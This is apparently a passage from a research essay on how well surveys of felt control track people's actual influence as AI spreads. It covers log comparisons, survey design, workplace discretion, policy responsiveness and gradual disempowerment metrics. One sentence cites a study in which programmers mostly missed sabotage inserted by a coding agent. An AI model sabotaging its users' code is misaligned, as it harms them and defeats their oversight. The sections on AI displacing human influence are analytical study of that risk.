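After seeing the analysis, participants on average gave themselves slightly more credit for shaping the goals and the chatbot slightly less. Individual ratings changed more than these averages suggest. The changes in the ten participants' ratings of their own part add up to 10 points in size, but the net change is only +2, so the increases must total 6 points and the decreases 4. If the analysis was right, some people had underrated their part and others had overrated it, so their original ratings were poorly calibrated but not generally inflated.

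For carrying out the work, the average change is as large as the average size of the changes regardless of direction, so nobody moved the other way. Participants had given themselves too much credit for work that the chatbot did. This reveals little about control, however, because a person who dictates every detail of a letter to a typist still decides what it says.

Participants' comments suggest more overestimation of their own control than their ratings do. Nine of the ten said the analysis had made them notice something new, and one was surprised by "how much the tool was making decisions without me explicitly stating them". Yet the average rating of the chatbot's role in shaping the goals fell. Perhaps participants had a vague sense that it contributed a great deal, then found that it had made many decisions but only minor ones. Ten people are too few to settle this.

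The study measured perceived contribution, which is close to influence but leaves out whether the result followed the person's wishes. Kim and colleagues report how far the ratings moved but not how far they were from CoTrace's scores, which is the gap discussed here. They acknowledge that participants may have shifted their ratings towards the numbers on the screen, as people often do when shown a number. Part of the change would then reflect deference to the tool. A comparison group that saw invented scores could show how large that part is.

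### More awareness without much more control

The findings on assistance suggest that people will feel more in control when a tool helps them succeed, but *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which this hardly happened. The paper tests a tool for programmers who run several AI coding agents at once. The tool plans the work, records what each agent does and shows on a dashboard which agent has finished or needs an answer. In August 2026, 16 people from the company that ran the study each worked for 20 minutes with the tool and 20 minutes without it, on two sets of six programming tasks. Half used the tool first.

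| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| "I had a clear overall picture of progress" (1 to 7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| "I felt efficient working this way" (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 5.44 |
| "I felt in control of what the agents were doing" (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Participants did more, felt more efficient and were much more aware of what was going on. Felt control rose by 0.38 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). By a rough calculation from that p-value, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 0.6 to a rise of about 1.3. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that felt control rose less than awareness did, but it can't show that felt control stayed the same.

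This study asks about control explicitly but has no independent measure of it, so we don't know whether the ratings were accurate. The model's influence, I, probably changed little for each agent, because people still steered the agents with the same kind of typed instructions as before. Participants also ran more agents at once (an average peak of 3.25 instead of 2.31), which left less attention for each. Long and colleagues add that some participants felt they had lost touch with the details, since they no longer had to piece together what each agent had done. One spoke of "giving up my internal representation". If all this is right, it was appropriate that the ratings barely changed, and the participants did not mistake good progress for control.

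The researchers could have used their screen recordings to count how often a participant's intervention changed what an agent did. Instead, participants rated this themselves, at 3.94 without the tool and 4.13 with it. Long and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 programmers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Asking such programmers how much control they had felt, just before showing them the sabotage, would come close to the missing comparison between self-reports and records.

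The study compared some ratings with logs. Participants whose ratings of planning and coordination rose more with the tool also tended to complete more tasks. Those whose ratings of monitoring rose more tended to feel more efficient, but the study found no reliable link between the increase in monitoring ratings and the number of tasks completed. This is weak evidence because the study had only 16 participants and tested several correlations, but it fits the idea that people judge their efficiency partly by how easy the work feels.

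### A steady answer while influence falls

Two examples with the model show why comparing self-reports with records takes more than one statistic. For simplicity, both assume that people report their felt control exactly, that noise is zero and that the log measures influence perfectly. The first is the earlier case in which the spread of AI assistance hides a loss of influence, now with logs from both surveys.

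| | First survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Actual influence (I) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Assistance inflation (u) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Resignation deflation (d) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Felt and reported control (I + u − d) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean report gap | 0.00 | 0.15 |

People have lost a quarter of their influence, and the survey does not detect the loss. A single comparison with logs at the time of the first survey would not have helped, because the mean gap was zero then. The researchers might well have concluded that the question was accurate and stopped collecting logs just before the answers became inaccurate.

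They could not have detected the problem from the correlation either. Suppose the figures in the table are averages, and people differ in influence but all have the same inflation and deflation at any one time. Each person's answer is then their influence plus a constant, so the correlation between answers and logs is 1 in both surveys. The problem shows up only in the change in the mean gap, from 0.00 to 0.15. Subtracting that change from 0.60 gives the corrected figure of 0.45.

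The same calculation can also show that a survey tracked change correctly. If the mean gap had been 0.15 both times, reported control would have been too high by the same amount on average, so a steady average report would still have meant steady average influence.

### A correct average of wrong answers

In the second example, everyone has an influence of 0.45. Half use an agent and have an inflation of 0.20 and no deflation. The other half are discouraged and have a deflation of 0.20 and no inflation.

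| | Influence | Reported control | Report gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent users | 0.45 | 0.65 | +0.20 |
| Discouraged people | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Every answer is wrong by 0.20, but the errors cancel out, so the average answer is exactly right. A researcher who calculated only the mean gap would miss these errors and would need the mean absolute gap, which is 0.20, to detect them.

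The survey's national average is accurate in the example, but other uses of the survey are misleading. If answers below 0.40 count as "little or no control", half of the population falls in that category, when the true share is zero. Comparing the groups is even more misleading. Agent users report 0.40 more control than discouraged people, so a newspaper could truthfully write that people who use AI agents feel far more in control of their lives. A reader would take this to mean that agents give people influence, although the agents in the example have given them none.

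There is no correlation to calculate here, because everyone's influence is the same and there is no order to get right. A slightly more realistic version has one. Let influence be 0.40 for half of each group and 0.50 for the other half. Influence then has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the gaps have one of 0.20, which gives

r = 0.05 / √(0.05² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.24

This correlation is low partly because people differ little in influence. If influence had a standard deviation of 0.20 instead, the same errors would give a correlation of 0.71. Because a low correlation can come from inaccurate answers or from a population of people with similar influence, researchers should report both the correlation and how much the logged measure varies.

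### Asking some respondents for their logs

Few surveys could collect logs from everyone. A cheaper design puts the question to all respondents and asks some of them to share their logs too. The people who do so form a validation subsample. If their mean report gap holds for everybody, researchers can correct the survey with it:

corrected average = average answer of all respondents − mean report gap in the subsample

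The subsample does not have to be large. If people's gaps have a standard deviation of 0.20, then 200 people give a mean gap with a standard error of 0.20/√200, or about 0.014. The standard error of the change between two such subsamples is about 0.02, so the rise of 0.15 in the example of falling influence would be easy to detect. To detect a slow drift, researchers would need to repeat the exercise every year or two with the same kind of log, because a new logging method could change the gap by itself.

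Letting people choose whether to share their logs causes a problem that is harder to fix than a small sample. Suppose that 30% agree and have a mean gap of 0.05 between their self-reports and their logs, while the other 70% have a mean gap of 0.20. The true mean gap is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.155. A correction based on the shared logs removes only 0.05, which leaves about two thirds of the error. A larger subsample of people who agree to share would make the 0.05 estimate more precise but would not reduce the remaining error.

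It is hard to guess which way this bias would run. People who monitor their agents closely may be willing to share logs, and they probably judge their control better than most. Others may agree because they have given up on privacy, and they may underrate their control in other matters too. Such choices can have a strong effect. In METR's second experiment, programmers left out tasks because they valued AI's help with them, and those were probably the tasks on which it helped most.

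Comparing the survey answers of people who share logs with those of people who refuse is a useful start, but two groups can give the same answers and have different gaps. Varying the payment tells researchers more. Suppose that they offer a random half of those invited £10 and the other half £50. With £10, 30% agree and their mean gap is 0.05. With £50, 50% agree and their mean gap is 0.09. The higher payment brought in an extra 20%, and their mean gap must be

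(0.5 × 0.09 − 0.3 × 0.05) / 0.2 = 0.15

People who needed more persuading had three times the gap of those who agreed at once. The half who never agreed may have a larger gap still, so researchers should at least say that the corrected figure is probably too high. Trends are less affected. If the people who refuse always have a gap 0.15 larger, the change over time in the subsample is still right, even though the level is wrong.

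Researchers should ask respondents about control before mentioning the logs, because someone who expects a check will answer more carefully than the rest of the sample. They should also prefer logs from the months before the survey, because people may change their behaviour when observed, which Parry and colleagues list among the weaknesses of tracking. A person who knows that researchers will read her log may start opening the plans she used to approve unread.

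Some people have no logs to share, such as a man who uses no AI himself but whose bank and insurer do. The records of how the bank's system treated him belong to the bank. A validation subsample of people with AI agents can't show how accurate his answer is, and he may be a more typical respondent than they are.

### When the record is the worse measure

So far the examples have assumed that the log is right, which no real log is. If *m* is the error in the logged measure, so that it records I + m, then for someone who reports her felt control exactly

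report gap = u − d + e − m

A gap of 0.15 between a person's self-report and the log can mean that she overstates her influence by 0.15, or equally that she is right and the log misses 0.15 of it, perhaps because she phoned the hotel. The gap alone can't show which is true, so it should not be taken to mean that the person erred.

There is good evidence that outside measures err. In Whitehall II, two managers rated the same job in 710 cases, and their agreement was between 0.49 and 0.57, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If managers agree only moderately with one another, workers can't agree closely with them all. Phone logs can count an app running in the background as use. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to review the same student's chatbot conversations, first without their tool, CoTrace, and then with it. The reviewers saw broadly similar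 patterns of AI use, but one gave the student's work a score of 0 and the other left it at 100. They disagreed about what the rules should be, and converting any log into an amount of control involves similar choices.

In the American study of job control, the outside measure looks worse than the workers' own reports. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the database's control score went with 36% lower odds of poor health among white men, but only about 16% lower odds among men from ethnic minorities. For the men's own reports of control, the figure was about 30% in both groups. A gloomy mood could lower both self-reported control and self-reported health, producing some of the link between them, but it should do so in both groups. Fujishiro and Koessler suggest that supervisors may give minority workers less freedom than white colleagues with the same job title, which a score for the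 whole occupation can't show. Using that score to correct the workers' answers would have made them less accurate.

In other cases it is much harder to tell who is right. Fujishiro and Koessler describe a study of workers in Stockholm in which blue-collar and skilled service workers rated their control higher than experts did, while white-collar workers and experts agreed. The blue-collar workers may have overrated their control. The experts, who presumably had office jobs, may also have overlooked small freedoms in a job they had never done.

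A third measure can help. Nutrition researchers, who face the same problem with what people say they eat, use a calculation called the method of triads. For controlling an AI agent, the three measures could be a survey answer, a logged measure and a rerun of the agent with altered requests. If the errors in the three are unrelated, the correlation between the answers and true influence is

√(r(answer, log) × r(answer, rerun) / r(log, rerun))

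If the answers correlate 0.3 with the log and 0.4 with the reruns, and the log and the reruns correlate 0.6 with each other, then the answers correlate √(0.3 × 0.4 / 0.6), or about 0.45, with true influence. The same calculation gives about 0.67 for the log and 0.89 for the reruns. The log would then be a better measure than the answers, but far from accurate enough to be the standard for judging them. The method doesn't measure the level of influence. It also assumes that the three measures have unrelated errors, which is doubtful here because a log and a rerun of the same agent would both miss the phone call to the hotel.

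The simplest check is for Ruth, the nurse who stopped asking for Fridays off, to ask for five of them over the next few months. If she gets four, the hospital's records were accurate about her, but if she gets none, they leave out something about her case.

A self-report that matches the log can still be wrong, because both can contain the same error. People who wrote with the opinionated assistant had typed or accepted every sentence, so a session log would often have supported their belief that the post was their own, even though the assistant had shifted their views.

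## Why control over one's own tasks does not add up to influence over institutions

The comparisons so far have checked a person's answer about something small, such as her hotel, her shifts or her food shopping, against a record of the same thing. The argument about gradual disempowerment concerns economies and states. Even if people judged their control over every daily task perfectly, a survey of those judgements could still miss a loss of influence over the institutions around them.

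### Four levels

A person may have control over a task, her own life, the organisation she works for or the political system. Actual influence means the same thing at each level, but the outcome that has to follow her wishes differs.

| Level | What would have to follow her wishes | A survey question about it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | How she does a piece of work | Job Content Questionnaire: "I have a lot of say about what happens on my job" |
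| Own life | Where she lives and what she does for a living | World Values Survey: freedom of choice and control over the way life turns out |
| Organisation | What her employer produces and which software it buys | European Social Survey: how far management allows her to influence policy decisions about the organisation's activities |
| Political system | Laws, taxes and who governs | American National Election Studies: "People like me don't have any say about what the government does" |

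An assembly-line worker may have no choice about how she fits a car door but still help set the speed of the line, because she sits on the works council that negotiates it. A freelance translator may choose every word and every working hour while a few agencies set the rates for her whole trade. If both answer the Job Content Questionnaire accurately, the translator scores higher on control, although the assembly worker has more influence over the terms of her work.

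Teams tend to have more say over how they divide tasks and schedule work than over who leads them. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life, interviewed 36,644 people in 35 countries for its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*. In the EU, team members decide how to divide up their tasks in 64% of cases, choose their timetable in 49% and choose the head of the team in 27%.

### A hundred officials

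Suppose a hundred officials, one in each of a country's towns, have to decide how to help residents who can't pay their heating bills. They all use the same AI assistant, which drafts plans for a grant, a loan and a discount. Each official picks the one she thinks best. If she had wanted the loan instead of the grant, her town would have offered loans, so she is right to report a great deal of control over the decision. The assistant never drafts a plan to insulate the houses, and no town adopts one.

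The officials could have written that plan themselves, just as the woman with the wedding trip could have mentioned a small hotel. But the harm doesn't depend on their being lazier than before. Suppose that without the assistant each official would have drawn up her own three options, with a 3% chance of thinking of insulation. The probability that at least one of the hundred would have thought of it is

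1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

so some town would almost certainly have considered it, and others could have copied the plan if it worked. Now give the assistant the same 3% chance, but let it draw up one list for everybody. The probability that any town considers insulation falls to 3%. Each official is exactly as likely as before to see the option on her list, and she chooses from the list as freely as before. The country has nearly lost its chance of discovering the idea.

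This loss is not visible in a hundred accurate answers, only in a comparison of different towns' plans. Its size depends on how many independent sources the drafts come from. With five assistants that differ as much as five officials would, the probability rises from 3% to about 14%. Even before AI, officials who all trained at the same college or hired the same consultants would have had a milder form of the problem. Residents may also ask for insulation at a meeting, whatever the drafts contain.

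In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that keeping issues off the agenda is also a form of power, and that researchers who study only who wins each decision will miss it. In the example, the assistant's developers have this power, though they may not want it. Kulveit and colleagues describe something similar in government, where politicians still make the decisions but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. An honest politician in that position would report that she made the decisions.

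### Less discretion at work

Since the early 1990s, the UK's Skills and Employment Survey has asked employees how much influence they have over how hard they work, what tasks they do, how they do them and the quality standards they work to. Researchers average the four answers, round the result and count a score equivalent to "a great deal" as high discretion. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?* (Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44% of employees had high discretion in 2012 and 34% in 2024. The figure for 1992 was 62%, according to *The Decline of Employee Participation in Britain* (2025), an article by Duncan Gallie for the IPA, which promotes employee involvement.

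Generative AI can't be the main cause, because the first large fall came between 1992 and 2001. The decline since 2017 has been nearly as steady as it was from 2012 to 2017, with no visible change in pace when chatbots arrived. AI could still have added to the decline while something else slowed it.

The measure can also make an individual employee's loss of discretion look larger than it is. If she moves from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" on three of the four questions, her average falls from 4 to 3.25 and she leaves the group with high discretion, though she still reports a fair amount of it. Part of the overall decline could reflect rising standards as the workforce became better educated over the 32 years. Only 32% of the people selected for the 2024 survey took part, although that should matter less to the trend if people refused for similar reasons in earlier years.

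Employees' influence over the organisation also fell, even as they had more chances to express their views. In 2024, 74% of employees said that management held meetings where they could do so, a higher share than in any earlier wave that Gallie and colleagues report. Only 28% said that they had a great deal or quite a lot of say in decisions that affected their work, down from 37% in 2001. Gallie's article for the IPA adds that roughly half of employees have seen consultative committees mainly as a way for management to pass information down. Counting meetings would therefore have suggested that participation was growing. The survey answers about influence seem to be the better measure here, because employees who attended the meetings know whether they led to anything.

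In the rest of Europe, the trend in reported control depends on the survey item. Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* shows that its index of skills and discretion has improved since 2010 because of better use of skills and more training. Over the same period, workers reported less influence over collective work processes and fewer chances to apply their own ideas, a decline that the combined index does not show. More employees could adapt their working hours within limits (22% in 2024, up from 16% in 2010), which gives them more control over their own lives.

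None of the four British questions covers the purpose of the work. A woman who handles insurance claims, for example, might decide which claims to open first, how to word her letters and when to phone a customer, and so rate her discretion as high. But her employer has set a target for the share of claims it pays, and a program sends her the claims it predicts she will refuse. If she wanted the firm to treat customers more generously, she could write kinder letters, but the total paid out would stay the same. She does have discretion, but she uses it to meet a goal she had no part in choosing. To detect this, a survey would have to ask how much say she had over the target.

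### Software that gives instructions

AI can increase employees' control over their tasks when they direct the software, and reduce it when the software directs them. Researchers at MIT (2026) report that employees have significant discretion over how they use generative AI. Under *algorithmic management*, by contrast, software does part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting the pace or monitoring performance. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, cites studies of algorithmic management that found loss of autonomy, closer surveillance and lower job satisfaction.

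Two papers from the European Commission's research centre use AIM-WORK, a survey of workers in all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) find that workers under algorithmic management tend to have less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. The link with autonomy is strongest when software directs how people carry out tasks and how fast they work, and the harm tends to grow when an employer combines several such practices. Because the survey covers one period, it can't show that the software came before the loss of autonomy, and firms may find the software easiest to install in jobs that were already tightly controlled. Eurofound finds that only a minority of workers report such practices, so algorithmic management can explain only part of any general trend.

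The other paper, *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), finds the losses almost exclusively in Central and Eastern Europe, while the effects in Western countries are mostly neutral. It argues that labour market institutions explain the difference. If so, influence at a higher level protects workers' control over their own tasks, for example when a works council negotiates what the scheduling software may do. But the countries differ in many other ways, and their workers may use the answer scale differently, as respondents in China and Mexico did.

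### Does policy follow public opinion?

At the level of the political system, the independent measure would be evidence that governments do what citizens want because they want it. The best-known attempt to find this is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in policy, and recorded whether the change happened within four years. For each proposal they estimated support among people with middle incomes (*M*) and among people at the 90th percentile of income (*A*), and added up which major interest groups were for and against it (*G*). With each measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their result was

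P(change happens) = constant + 0.03M + 0.76A + 0.56G

If middle-income support goes from its lowest value to its highest while the other two stay constant, the probability of the change rises by 3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same shift in affluent support goes with a 76-point rise.

Gilens and Page applied the test of actual influence to the wishes of a whole group. When considered alone, middle-income Americans' opinions predicted policy (with a coefficient of 0.64), because rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. They concluded that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but mainly when affluent people want it too.

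Critics think the data can't support this. The preferences of middle-income and rich citizens correlate at about 0.78, which leaves few cases that can show whom the government follows when they disagree. Omar Bashir argued in 2015, using simulations, that the test tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens by a wide margin, and that the model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Peter Enns argued that if two groups' opinions are so close, a government that follows one of them will end up roughly where the other wants it.

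Gilens replied to Enns that representation by coincidence is insufficient because it lasts only as long as the interests of middle-income and affluent citizens coincide. If those interests diverge, middle-income citizens have no other means of being represented. In his earlier book *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens examined proposals on which middle-income and affluent support differed by at least ten points. On these proposals, policy followed the preferences of the affluent, and middle-income support made almost no difference.

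Counting wins also makes the groups look more equal in influence than they are, because most proposed changes fail whoever supports them. Suppose a government listens only to the rich, making 40% of the changes they favour and 20% of those they oppose. In 100 disputes, half over changes that only the rich want and half over changes that only the middle wants, the rich win 20 of the first kind and 40 of the second. The middle wins the other 40 despite having no influence.

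The evidence that affluent Americans have more influence over policy than the middle class is fairly good, but the evidence that the middle class has almost none is much weaker. Ruben Mathisen's *Affluence and Influence in a Social Democracy* (2023) found that policy also responds more to affluent citizens in Norway, where money plays a far smaller part in elections, so campaign donations can't be the whole explanation. All these studies are limited to proposals that somebody thought to put in a questionnaire.

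The dispute leaves researchers without an agreed standard for checking reports of external efficacy. If Gilens and Page are right, a middle-income American who agrees that people like her have no say is correct, and her richer neighbour who agrees is wrong. If the critics are right, both have some say, in nearly equal amounts. Researchers can't calculate the report gap for influence over institutions until they settle what the record shows about each group's influence.

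The trend in the answers is also hard to interpret. In the American National Election Studies, about three in ten people agreed with the statement in the 1950s and about four in ten by the early 1970s, even though the Voting Rights Act of 1965 had given large numbers of Black Americans in the South an effective vote for the first time. The Vietnam War and political unrest probably did more to raise agreement than any loss of influence did.

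### A voter who is right to say she has no say

In a country where the government always does what the majority wants and ten million people vote on every question, no single vote changes the result unless the others split exactly evenly. Each voter can therefore truthfully report having no say. Ten million people in a dictatorship could truthfully give the same answer, so these reports cannot show whether a government follows the majority.

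In real elections, the chance of casting the deciding vote is very small. Andrew Gelman, Aaron Edlin and Nate Silver estimated that it averaged about 1 in 60 million in the 2008 US presidential election. People who report having little say as individuals are therefore right almost everywhere, and their answers don't show how responsive their government is. Asking about "people like me" comes closer to what Gilens and Page estimated, although a respondent may take the phrase to mean her class, her party, her region or everyone who isn't a politician. Asking how much difference it would make if most people with her income changed their minds would be clumsier, but the answers would be easier to compare with Gilens and Page's figures.

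### Measuring the systems instead

Researchers could look directly for signs of human influence in the economy, culture and politics, instead of asking people how much control they have. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for each of these areas.

| System | Proposed metrics | What survey answers capture |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP as well as labour's; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; how much AI systems spend unsupervised; how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Whether workers feel that they have a say in their jobs |
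| Culture | The share of popular content that people mainly create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; how well AI can persuade and move people | Very little, since people whose views an AI has shifted may think the views are their own |
| Politics | How complex legislation is; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces; how well democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes | Whether citizens feel that government responds to them |

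Some of these could reveal a loss of influence even when people feel in control. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending at around 70% in recent decades. If labour's share fell to 30%, the fall would be visible however satisfied people were with their AI agents. In the example of the officials, counting who drafts the plans would show that one assistant drafted all hundred.

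But most of the metrics measure how much AI does, not how little influence people have. A booking agent that asks good questions would raise the count of decisions made by AI even if it gave the traveller more influence. The same is true of a hundred officials' assistants, each adapted to its user. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Other metrics are loose proxies. Legal complexity, for example, can increase because the economy becomes more complex, and a short law can give a minister unlimited power.

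Only the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms concerns influence itself, and measuring it would require studies like Gilens and Page's, with all their problems. These measurements would also have to begin before AI does much of the government's work, to provide a baseline for later figures. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the links between systems, such as how much companies use AI in lobbying, because losing influence in the economy can lead to losing it in politics.

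Surveys capture things that metrics such as GDP leave out, including whether workers object to how their employer uses AI, whether citizens want more control than they have, and whether they have tried to get it. These objections and wishes matter partly because people act on them.

### Reported control as a cause

In the gradual scenarios, losses of influence reinforce one another and society slides towards catastrophe without anyone getting angry enough to stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this unlikely because people respond to their interpretation of a situation. He cites bank runs, in which customers who believe that a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. By the same reasoning, a mistaken belief about control can have real effects.

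The evidence is strongest for political participation. People who feel politically effective vote and campaign more, and a meta-analysis of dozens of survey studies by Jennifer Oser and colleagues (2022) found a positive relationship for both online and offline activity. Most such studies question people only once, so they can't establish which came first. Steven Finkel's *Reciprocal Effects of Participation and Political Efficacy* (1985) used repeated interviews with the same Americans in the 1970s and found effects in both directions for external efficacy, the feeling that government responds. People who had this feeling took part more, and taking part strengthened it. If that is right, a fall in felt influence can reduce participation and so lower felt influence further.

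Studies of job control and health have large samples but find modest effects. Gallie and colleagues cite research on people with intense work, in which those with little control had on average a 30% higher risk of heart disease than those with a lot. A pooled analysis of almost 200,000 Europeans by Mika Kivimäki and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in 2012, found that people whose jobs combined high demands with low control had about a 23% higher risk of coronary heart disease than everyone else. The researchers estimated that this combination accounted for roughly 3% of cases. They asked people about their control and then followed them for years, which makes it less likely that illness caused the answers, but poorer working conditions in general could explain some of the difference. These studies also don't separate feeling in control from being in control. In the Whitehall II study,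 managers' ratings of workers' control predicted health about as well as the workers' own ratings.

The link between felt control and demands for change is less well established. In the British survey, 78% of employees with high influence over organisational decisions had suggested improvements more than once in the past year, compared with 50% of those with little or none. Gallie and colleagues say their findings don't prove causation. Managers may listen more to people who make suggestions. Tech Brew's *Workers who have less say in AI adoption report lower job satisfaction* (2025) describes a similar link. Dissatisfied workers might press for a say in how their employer uses AI, or might keep quiet. Eurofound found that 25% of women and 21% of men would be afraid to ask for better working conditions.

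Low reported control can therefore lead to protest or to withdrawal, which have opposite effects on how much influence people keep. The sociologist William Gamson suggested in 1968 that people are most likely to mobilise when they feel capable of political action and distrust the authorities, though later tests have had mixed results. If he was right, the people most likely to resist a loss of influence are those who say that they understand politics well but that government ignores people like them. An index that averaged external and internal efficacy would give them the same middling score as people who trust the government to listen but find politics too complicated to follow.
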